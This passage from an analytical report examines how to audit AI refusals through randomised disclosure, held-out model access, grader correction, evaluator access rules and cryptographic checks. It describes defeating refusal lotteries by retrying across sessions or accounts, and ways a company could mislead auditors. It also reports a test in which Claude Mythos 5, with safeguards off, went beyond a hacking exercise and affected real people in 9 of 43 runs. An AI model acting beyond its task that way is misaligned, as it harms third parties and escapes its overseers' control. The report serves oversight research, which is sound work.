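| Partly degraded | 0.7 | 52.7% | 19.4% |

The predictions the gate refused did fail more often than those it allowed, but in the normal environment about two-thirds of them would have been correct. The allowed predictions failed about 20% of the time in both environments, so their failure rate did not show the difference between the two. Li and colleagues estimated the failure rate for all predictions, refused and allowed, by giving each refused prediction that the robot acted on a weight of 1/ε. Their estimate was 21% to 24% in the normal environment and 31% to 33% in the degraded one.

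A separate test in a drone simulator compared the predictions the drone acted on with all candidate predictions made in similar surroundings and equally far ahead. The candidates failed more often than those the drone acted on, by 1 percentage point with the best-trained model, 5 points with a middling one and 10 points with the weakest. Grouping similar cases therefore did not make the observed ones representative, and the weakest model, which most needed checking, had the largest error.

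This setting differs greatly from chat refusals. A failure in the simulation did no harm, so the researchers could override up to half of the refusals. Failures were common, and the simulator recorded them automatically within the same run. Nobody was trying to trick the gate. Even these researchers didn't override refusals at random on a real robot arm. A refusal there led to a cautious probing movement instead, so the outcome of the original action remained unknown.

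Lotteries can also test the statistical methods used when there is no lottery. In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) used the German lender's 1,967 unscored loans, which they describe as approved at random, to check several methods of predicting how well a credit-scoring model would rank new applicants by risk. Predictions that ignored the rejected applicants were typically off by 0.123 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Reweighting the accepted applicants to resemble everyone who applied did no better, with an error of 0.128. A method that gave rejected applicants provisional outcomes, based on an existing credit score, cut the error to 0.011.

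An adapted version of the doubly robust estimator couldn't handle that measure, and it did worse than ignoring the rejected applicants on both measures it could handle. The lender could not have known which of these corrections to trust without the unscored loans. An AI company could likewise use a single round of disclosure to check whether a danger score or a slope limit fitted to answered requests works on declined ones.

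The sample left the lender with about 1,300 bad loans. The applicants in the sample were also riskier than its other applicants, which may account for part of each measured error. To avoid this problem, a lottery for refusals would have to cover the same traffic and period as the refusals being audited.

### Rates that vary with the danger

The value of ε can vary between requests. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's 2018 talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, starts with a flat rate. Suppose a fraud model would block 100,000 out of a million payments, and the company lets a random 5% of those 100,000 through. If 4,000 of the 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent, then about 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent. If another 10,000 fraudulent payments score too low to be blocked, the model catches about 80,000 out of 90,000 fraudulent payments, or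 89%.

A flat rate wastes money because it lets through many payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. Manapat suggests giving the lottery a budget, perhaps $10,000 a month of fraud deliberately let through, and spending most of it near the cut-off, where the model's predictions are least certain. A payment just above the cut-off might have a substantial chance of going through, while one with the highest score might have a 1 in 10,000 chance. The company records each payment's probability p of going through, and later counts each payment that went through 1/p times. It can then use the same records to test any other cut-off or a new model.

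An AI company could randomise refusals for requests near a filter's threshold. But each answered request would be weighted by the inverse of its probability of being answered, so those with low probabilities would get large weights. At Stripe, a single payment with a weight of 10,000 could make the estimates jump when it entered the 90-day window used for the calculation, and again when it left.

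The problem is worse when a few answers could do far more harm than the rest. Suppose one of the 40,000 withheld answers would do 10,000 units of harm and the others none. With ε = 1%, the lottery has a 99% chance of missing that answer. If it does, the auditor estimates zero total harm, with a standard margin of error of zero because every revealed answer has the same score. If the lottery does reveal the harmful answer, the auditor multiplies 10,000 by 100 and reports a million. The estimates would average to the correct total of 10,000 over many lotteries, but the auditor runs only one.

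*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* also considers the opposite approach, in which the people whom the model rates lowest have the best chance of random acceptance. This is meant to find people whom the system wrongly rejects, and it finds them faster. In one simulation, the system eventually approved 22.9% of applications from the wrongly excluded group, compared with 14.9% under a flat rate. But the people least likely to repay also become the most likely to receive a loan they can't afford.

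The rate at which declined requests are randomly chosen to be answered should fall as the danger rises if users receive the answers, but it can rise if only the auditor sees them, because no user then gains anything from a dangerous answer. Suppose 1,000 of the 40,000 declined requests concern weapons capable of mass casualties. A flat 1% rate would reveal ten of those answers, and even if all ten were harmless, the true share of harmful answers among the 1,000 could be as high as 26%. If only the auditor saw the answers, the company could disclose all 1,000 and still sample the other 39,000 at 1%.

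### Asking until the lottery pays

If every attempt gets a new draw, a user can beat a lottery by asking again. At ε = 1%, 69 attempts give an even chance of getting an answer, and 299 give a 95% chance. Someone who needs ten answers for a dangerous project would have to make about 1,000 attempts on average, which a script could do in an afternoon.

Manapat noticed that this problem also affects the statistics. A fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row, and the calculations wrongly assume those attempts are independent. The solution was to make one random draw per payment session and allow either every attempt in it or none.

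Randomising refusals by session would improve the statistics but weaken security. A user could open new sessions, test each one with a request that the system normally declines, and continue in the first session that answers. This would take about 100 sessions on average, after which the system would answer the other nine requests too. The auditor could then observe some completed projects, which is almost impossible when each request has its own draw, but users could also complete them more easily.

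If the system drew once per account and kept the result, an attacker would have to open about 100 accounts instead. The strength of this protection depends on how hard accounts are to get. Tying the draw to the wording of the request would be weaker, because an attacker could get a new draw by changing the wording slightly. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* raises a similar difficulty in lending, where people can apply to several banks, each with its own lottery.

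Randomised disclosure avoids all of this. The user gets a refusal whether or not the lottery picks the request, so they gain nothing by trying to be picked.

### Who bears the risk

Stripe can estimate what its lottery costs because most of what it risks is money. The possible harm from a randomly approved loan is harder to calculate. The South African loans cost 200% a year, and a borrower who couldn't repay would have faced collection agencies and possibly a court summons. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* points out that people may take an offer of credit as a sign that the lender believes they can repay it. An approval decided by a coin toss could then leave them with a damaged credit record.

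Still, a borrower chooses whether to take the loan. When a chatbot explains how to break into a network, the risk falls on the network's owner, who never agreed to it and whose consent can't be obtained through terms of service. With requests about suicide methods, the user is the one in danger and may be in no state to weigh the risk. A company could hardly defend answering such a user to make an estimate more precise.

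One objection to keeping the lottery secret is that the company would be experimenting on the public without telling them. But telling chatbot users about it would encourage them to keep trying, which would distort the results, so the company would have a reason to conceal it. Karlan and Zinman's applicants didn't know about the random step either, and telling them might have changed how they behaved.

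A random rule also treats people with identical records differently, which, as *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* notes, is hard to explain to someone who asks why they were turned down. The paper suggests that this might pass as fair in lending but could violate the constitutional right to equal treatment in decisions about criminal defendants. A biology student whose homework question the random rule still refuses has less at stake than a defendant and would be no worse off than under the present policy.

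The paper's alternative is *recourse*, telling rejected people what they could change to be accepted. This gives them some control, and in the paper's simulations it often corrected the system faster than random acceptance. AI companies offer something similar when they let security professionals apply for fewer refusals. But people who can't meet the conditions never get through, so the system gets no data on them.

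Randomised refusal therefore has a fairly narrow role. It is easiest to justify where the likely harm is small and reversible and falls mostly on the user, and where refusing probably does some damage. Requests in the outer part of a biology filter's safety margin might qualify, but requests for instructions on culturing a pathogen would not at any value of ε.

### Harms too grave to randomise

A critic can reply that exempting the most dangerous categories from the lottery leaves out the requests that an audit of refusals is mainly meant to assess. Refusals in those categories would stay deterministic, so the worst-case bound would still apply to them.

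The arithmetic supports the critic. Suppose the 1,000 mass-casualty requests are exempt from the lottery, which reveals answers to 390 of the remaining 39,000. If 39 of those answers are harmful, between about 2,700 and 5,100 of the 39,000 would have been harmful. Any number of the exempt requests could be harmful too, which raises the upper end to about 6,100. This wider range is tolerable if every harm counts the same. But if each mass-casualty answer counts 1,000 times as much as an ordinary harmful one, the upper end is over a million, almost all of it from the 1,000 requests the auditor never sampled.

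But including those requests would not have helped much. To show that a harm occurs less than once in r answers, an auditor has to deliver about 3r answers without seeing it. If the harm does occur once in r answers, delivering 3r of them will cause it three times on average, whatever the value of r. For example, showing that answering such questions leads to a catastrophe less than once in a million times would take about 3 million answers. If the rate were exactly one in a million, those answers would cause about three catastrophes on average. A lottery with fewer answers would be less dangerous, but it could not rule out a rate that low.

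The objection is right that these are the harms an audit most needs to bound, but delivering answers at random is a bad way to bound them, even apart from the ethics. Disclosure can partly bound them. Specialists could read all 1,000 withheld answers and report that 20 contained a working method, or that none did. If none did, the hazard would be low, and so would the harm of answering those particular requests with that model.

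If 20 did, the auditor would still have to judge how many of the people asking could have used them and what else they would have needed. That judgement would have to rest on evidence from outside the lottery, such as police records of past attempts or laboratory studies of how much an AI system helps a novice.

Disclosure also has risks, because someone has to generate the dangerous text, store it and show it to reviewers, any of whom could leak it. A collection of 1,000 answers about mass-casualty weapons would be worth stealing, even if no user had received one. Producing sexual images of children for an auditor would be a crime in many countries, so the company would have to leave that category out of both lotteries. The auditor would also have to trust the company to draw the sample honestly.

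## What access behind the refusal would reveal, and whether it can be trusted

A disclosure lottery is one form of *held-out access*, which lets an auditor see behind a refusal while users still get the refusal. A company could instead switch off the filters for the auditor, or hand over a version of the model that never had refusal training. The auditor learns something different in each case, and it isn't always what the user would have read had the system answered.

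### Switching off the filters

With the filters off, an auditor can resend a request that a filter blocked and read what the model writes. This works only if the model answers, and a model with its own refusal training may still decline the request.

In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how refusals divide between a guard, a filter that reads each prompt first, and the model behind it. They tested two small open models with harmful prompts in batches of 100. When the guard blocks a prompt, it substitutes a fixed sentence and the model never receives the prompt. Anyone running the pipeline can count the guard's refusals by searching for that sentence, and the model's with a refusal detector. In the realistic setting, the guard blocked 28 to 30 prompts in each batch and the model refused another 34 to 44. In an artificial setting, where the guard received a plain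 version of each request, it blocked 98 and the model refused about one.

In the realistic setting, about 70 more prompts per batch reached the model, which refused between 47% and 63% of them. An auditor who switched off the stronger guard would have found that the model also refused roughly half of the prompts the guard had blocked. In another test, two pipelines built on the same model refused 100 and 91 of 100 harmful prompts. The first pipeline's guard produced 99 of its 100 refusals. The second pipeline's guard produced none of its 91, so switching that guard off would have revealed nothing.

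The auditor's findings also depend on the model. In one comparison without any guard, Pixtral-12B gave harmful answers to 60% of the prompts and Qwen3-VL-8B to 6%. Zhang, Guan and colleagues stress that counting which layer refused doesn't measure how much harm each layer prevented.

Suppose filters cause 30,000 of the imaginary system's 40,000 refusals and the model causes the other 10,000. With the filters off, the model declines 15,000 of the 30,000 and answers the rest, and 1,500 of those answers are harmful. The auditor now knows that a complete failure of the filters would add 1,500 harmful answers per million requests. But the model still declines 25,000 requests, and the auditor does not know what it would have written for those.

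### Removing the refusal training

A *helpful-only model* answers most of what the deployed model declines, but it is a different model, so its answers are only evidence about what the deployed model would have written. They could overstate the hazard, because the deployed model might leave out the dangerous details if it did answer. They could also understate it, because a company may put less work into a version it never sells.

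The auditor can compare the two models on requests that both answer, as with two companies' systems, but still has to extrapolate from those results to the declined requests.

A helpful-only model is better suited to showing what someone could do with a stolen copy of the model after removing its refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports such a test, in which the model planned and ran a simulated covert influence campaign. The helpful-only variant was more capable than the earlier Opus 5 and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1. The test measures the model's ability, so an auditor would learn the same thing from it whether the public product declined all such requests or none.

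### Asking again after an abstention

Some systems decline because they lack the answer, and an evaluator can then ask for a guess. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with factual questions that have checkable answers. The model either answers or abstains with "I don't know", and after each abstention the researchers make it give its best guess. Their method asks the model to state its confidence, gives it some principles of honesty, and announces a payoff of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining.

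GPT-5 mini answered 56% of a set of questions about obscure facts under this method, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The published figures imply that about 80% of the guesses it withheld were wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, that is about 200 wrong answers among the 564 it gave and 350 among the 436 it withheld.

Under a simpler instruction to admit uncertainty, the same model answered 29% of the questions and got 22% of those wrong. Forcing it to guess on the rest showed that it had withheld about 255 correct answers per 1,000 questions, compared with about 86 under the researchers' method. The visible answers alone would have made the simpler instruction look better. An auditor of safety refusals would want to make the same comparison, counting withheld answers that were harmless instead of correct.

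The procedure doesn't transfer directly to safety refusals, which Zong and colleagues distinguish from their subject. A model that declines a weapons question for safety reasons will usually decline again when pressed, so the second stage would need a helpful-only model. Even for factual questions, asking for a guess is a new prompt, and the guess may differ from what the model would have written the first time. There is also no answer key for scoring harm.

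### Real requests and secure environments

In all of these arrangements, the auditor may have to supply the prompts. The auditor could instead use a random sample of real requests that the system declined, with answers that the company generates afterwards. This identifies the average hazard behind the refusals, as randomised disclosure does, but it also exposes private messages, some from people in distress.

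The auditor could instead work inside the company's systems, so that the model's parameters never leave the developer's servers. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to do this, including on-site reading rooms, accounts that expire automatically and logs of everything the evaluator opens. Secure enclaves let parties compute on data without revealing it to one another, but everyone has to be online at the same time.

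In such an environment, an auditor could run an automatic grader over all 40,000 withheld answers and take away only the counts. The counts would need correcting for the grader's mistakes:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the grader detects 90% of harmful answers, wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones and flags 4,320 of the 40,000 withheld answers (10.8%), the true share of harmful answers is (0.108 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 10%. Experts have to estimate the detection and false-flag rates by reading some of the withheld answers themselves, because a grader that does well on ordinary answers may do badly on virology protocols.

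Access to the filters' scores would also allow the estimate at a filter's cut-off, for requests just above the line.

### Why the withheld answers are not enough

An auditor with unfiltered answers to a perfect sample of live traffic could compute E[H], the counterfactual score of Choe and colleagues, even without a record of which requests the deployed system declined. E[H] is a plain average over the unfiltered answers.

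Access to the model with its safeguards off is not enough to estimate E[H | R = 1], the average harm behind the refusals, because the auditor can't tell which answers to average without knowing which requests the system refuses. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos. With all the safeguards off, both would give an auditor the same results, although the two products decline different requests. To judge Fable's refusals, the auditor therefore also needs to know which requests Fable declines.

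Overall figures from the deployed system partly fill the gap. Rearranging the identity for E[H] gives

E[H | R = 1] = (E[H] − P(R = 0) · E[H | R = 0]) / P(R = 1)

Suppose the auditor grades unfiltered answers to 10,000 live requests and finds 50 harmful ones. Subtracting the known 960 per million and dividing by the 4% refusal rate gives an estimate that about 10% of declined requests would get harmful answers, with a margin of error of 3.4 percentage points. If the auditor also had a record of which 400 requests the deployed system declined, grading only those 400 answers would reduce the margin to 2.9 points.

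The matched record also shows how well the refusals separate harmful answers from harmless ones. Zong and colleagues calculate the share of wrong answers that a model withholds and the share of correct answers that it gives. If 4,000 of the imaginary system's withheld answers would have been harmful, it withholds 81% of the 4,960 harmful answers and gives 96% of the harmless ones. The unfiltered answers alone are not enough to calculate either share.

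The auditor's requests also have to resemble live traffic. Suppose an auditor writes equal numbers of weapons prompts and other prompts that the system declines, and finds that 50% of the withheld weapons answers and 5% of the others are harmful. Overall, 27.5% of the withheld answers in the test are harmful. But if weapons questions make up only 1,000 of the 40,000 real refusals, weighting the results by the real mix lowers that figure to 6.1%. The company could supply the counts for each category without disclosing anyone's messages. The correction would still fail if the auditor's weapons prompts were more explicit than the public's, since the counts describe only broad categories.

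### From hazardous text to harm

A specialist who reads a withheld protocol can judge whether it would work for a competent user, but its usefulness to the person who asked depends on that person. Two studies from February 2026 examined this by comparing novices who had AI help with novices who had only the internet.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compares novices with and without AI help on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Those with help were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also beat experts who had only the internet. But the AI models working alone often did better than the novices they were helping, so the novices didn't get all they could from the models. A grader who judged only the models' own answers would have overestimated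 what these users could do with them.

Laboratory results were different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted hands-on tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus. Earlier hands-on studies were pilots with ten or fewer participants, or covered only a short period. In this trial, 5.2% of the participants with AI help completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference chance could easily explain. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. A pooled estimate put its chance of success on a typical task at 1.4 times the other group's, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

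That range includes a slight hindrance and a large benefit, and the trial used models from mid-2025. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that the newer model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. An auditor who used the trial's figure for a late-2026 model would probably underestimate how much it helps.

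The estimated harm depends heavily on which study the auditor uses to judge how much an answer helps an attacker. Suppose specialists find that 20 withheld answers contain a working method, that one asker in 100 intends harm, and that such a person has a 1% chance of success without help. If an answer multiplies that chance by 1.4, the 20 answers would lead to 0.0008 additional attacks on average. If it multiplies the chance by 4.16, they would lead to 0.0063, about eight times as many. The 1.4 figure comes from laboratory work and the 4.16 figure from accuracy on computer-based tasks, so the 1.4 figure is closer to what the auditor needs, though it is less certain.

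Neither study helps assess the figure of one in 100, because the participants were volunteers doing tasks that researchers had set, whereas counterfactual harm depends on the people who sent the declined requests.

### What outside testers get

Charnock and colleagues sort access for outside evaluators into three levels, each of which adds to the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information and time |
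|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries to the model, its helpful-only version and earlier training versions; its written reasoning; filters on or off | List of safeguards and how well the filters perform; at least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, token probabilities and the filters' responses | Detailed methods of the company's own tests; at least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Internal activations and direct access to the filters | Filter thresholds and full internal reports; more than 20 business days |

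A helpful-only model and an interface with filters off both belong to the lowest level, which the researchers still class as black-box access. But no level includes a sample of the live requests the system declined. The levels are for evaluating dangerous capabilities, and an evaluator can test for those without knowing what the public asked the model.

The researchers read the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, as requiring at least AL1. Once a model with systemic risk is on the market, signatories must give enough independent evaluators free access to its most capable public version and to the matching version with the fewest safety mitigations, "such as the helpful-only model version, if it exists". An evaluator could send the same prompts to both versions and see which ones the public version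 declines and how the other version answers them. However, the obligation applies to versions of a model, and the chapter's recitals distinguish models from the complete AI systems built on them, so an evaluator might receive the public model without some of the filters that apply to ordinary users.

Signatories must also have outside evaluators test a model before release, and 20 business days counts as enough time for most tests. They are exempt if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed assessment, or if they search early and can't find qualified evaluators. After release, they can't normally delay an evaluator's findings by more than 30 business days.

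Under the same *Code of Practice*, a company's report to the EU's AI Office must compare the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out. The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can request more. Five samples can't establish much, because even if all five were harmless, the true share of harmful outputs could still be as high as 45%. The inputs are also test prompts rather than requests from users.

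Outside evaluators have often had less access than this. According to Charnock and colleagues, they had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-5, OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, read some of the model's reasoning. OpenAI also attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results, but METR had to take that assurance on trust. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes more access, including to several versions of their filters, the filters' scores and documented weaknesses.

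Companies can also influence what evaluators publish. METR (2026) based its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 on API access and some information from Anthropic. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed all this at the top of the page and published a separate assessment that drew on much more internal information. Both concerned the model's ability to speed up AI research, so readers can't learn much about refusals from either.

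Access can also disappear at short notice. In September 2026, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not given the model to the UK AI Security Institute before release, although similar American organisations had received it. It was the first Anthropic model the institute had missed. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra only a week earlier.

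Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) cited Politico's reporting that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from the institute until American officials had tested them. By 12 October the US had reversed that request, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" of testing the latest models. But he was careful when asked whether the arrangement would last, because Britain relies on another country's technology (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

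Testing a model with its filters off can itself cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with its cyber safeguards disabled and with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. Those actions could not have reached anyone without internet access, which UK AISI no longer provides by default in its cyber tests. An auditor can grade withheld text without a connection, but may have to simulate the outside world to learn what an AI agent would have done.

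### A false reason that fits the facts

When Anthropic's interface returns a refusal, it can include a category and a one-sentence explanation. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) proves that a user can't verify such an explanation from a single request. The paper compares the remote service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them it's because of their shoes.

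The proof divides each request x into two parts: the features that the company is willing to cite, x_L, and those that it wants to hide, x_D. The real rule C uses both and declines the request. The company then invents a second rule C′ that uses only x_L and reaches the same decision in this one case:

C′(x_L) = C(x_L, x_D)

It explains C′ and passes this off as the reason for its decision. A suitable C′ always exists. The crudest one declines this exact request and accepts every other, but many rules that are more natural also work. The user can check that the explanation describes their request and leads to a refusal, but both checks will succeed because C′ would decline the request.

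An auditor can expose the lie by comparing several requests. If the hidden features x_D ever change the decision, there must be two requests with the same x_L but different x_D where the system declines one and answers the other. A rule based on x_L alone would treat both the same way. Anti-discrimination groups test real bouncers this way, by sending people who differ only in the suspected characteristic. Such a pair is hard to find when the auditor doesn't know what the company is hiding, and Le Merrer and Trédan found that an observer's chance of catching the inconsistency is low in practical settings.

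Suppose a company declined questions about a competitor's software and labelled them all "cyber". An auditor who suspected this could send pairs of questions that differed only in the product's name. If the refusals depended instead on a hidden flag on the user's account, the auditor would need accounts with and without the flag. The proof shows that a company could deceive people in this way, but it is not evidence that any AI company does. Even an honest reason would explain only why the system declined, not how harmful the withheld answer would have been.

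Held-out access has a similar weakness. A company could connect the auditor's interface to a weaker model to make its own model look harmless, or to a stronger one to make its filters look indispensable. The auditor can compare the interface with the public product on requests that both answer. But the public product gives no answer to compare on requests it always declines, and a dishonest company could switch models for those requests alone.

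### The app and the developer interface

Refusals can differ between access routes without any dishonesty. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, always refused Scarso and colleagues' prompt on its website and never through the programming interface. Chance doesn't explain this difference, since a split this complete would have a probability of about one in three billion if both routes had the same refusal rate. But a single prompt doesn't show how common such differences are.

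Auditors tend to use the programming interface because they can automate it, while most of the public uses the apps. Some safeguards, such as Anthropic's rerouting of declined requests, depend on which of the two is used. An audit may therefore include refusals that don't occur in the apps, or miss some that do.

The programming interface is also a poor substitute for held-out access, because it can give different answers from the route that users take. An auditor needs the company to remove the refusal from that route and change nothing else.

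### What a cryptographic audit can prove

Cryptography can partly address model switching. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check that a company runs the model it advertises without giving the auditor the model. The company first publishes a *commitment* to the model, a digital fingerprint that fixes the contents without revealing them. As the model writes, the company also commits to the scores used to choose each token. The auditor sends ordinary-looking requests and, after receiving the replies, demands a proof of how far those scores are from the ones the committed model would have produced with perfect arithmetic. Substituting another model causes larger differences than the small rounding errors expected from an honest company.

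Proofs are expensive, so the auditor demands them for only a few requests. If the company cheats on a share α of requests and a proof exposes each case of cheating with probability d, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of catching it is

N = log(0.05) / log(1 − α · d)

With α = 10% and d = 1%, N is about 3,000, a tiny fraction of a large company's traffic. The researchers' prototype reduced the server's capacity by about 1%.

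The method is meant to catch companies that cheat to save money, by using a cheaper model, cutting numerical precision too far or overstating the number of tokens to bill. Guo and colleagues assume that such a company misbehaves on at least 10% of requests, since cheating less often would save it little. A company that wanted to mislead an audit of its refusals could cheat far less often. If it switched models only for the 4% of requests that the imaginary system declines, the same formula puts the number of checks needed at about 7,500. If it switched only for the 1,000 mass-casualty requests in a million, the number would be about 300,000.

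The researchers also assume that the company can't distinguish the auditor's requests from a customer's, but it can if only auditors use the interface. The auditor could then demand a proof for every answer, which is feasible for a few hundred withheld answers. These proofs would show that the answers came from the committed model, and random checks on ordinary traffic could show that the same model produces the answers the public receives. However, when a filter blocks a request before the model runs, there are no token scores to check. A proof that the right model produced an answer also doesn't show whether the answer is dangerous.

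*IMMACULATE* also doesn't show that a disclosure lottery was honest. It checks how the company computed an answer, but a company would rig the lottery by choosing which answers to show. It could quietly pick the 400 mildest answers and still prove that all of them came from the right model.

The same kind of commitment could prevent the company from swapping one request for another once it knows which ones the auditor has drawn. The company would commit to a numbered list of the day's declined requests before the auditor draws the numbers. But it could still leave a request off the list.

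To test for omissions, the auditor could send requests that the system declines and later ask to see them on the list. If the company left off a random 5% of refusals, 59 planted requests would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. If it left off only the requests with the worst answers, the planted requests would have to be of that kind and look as if they came from real users. If the system gave users a receipt with each refusal, they could check the list themselves, but people who have asked for help with a weapon are unlikely to report that their request is missing.
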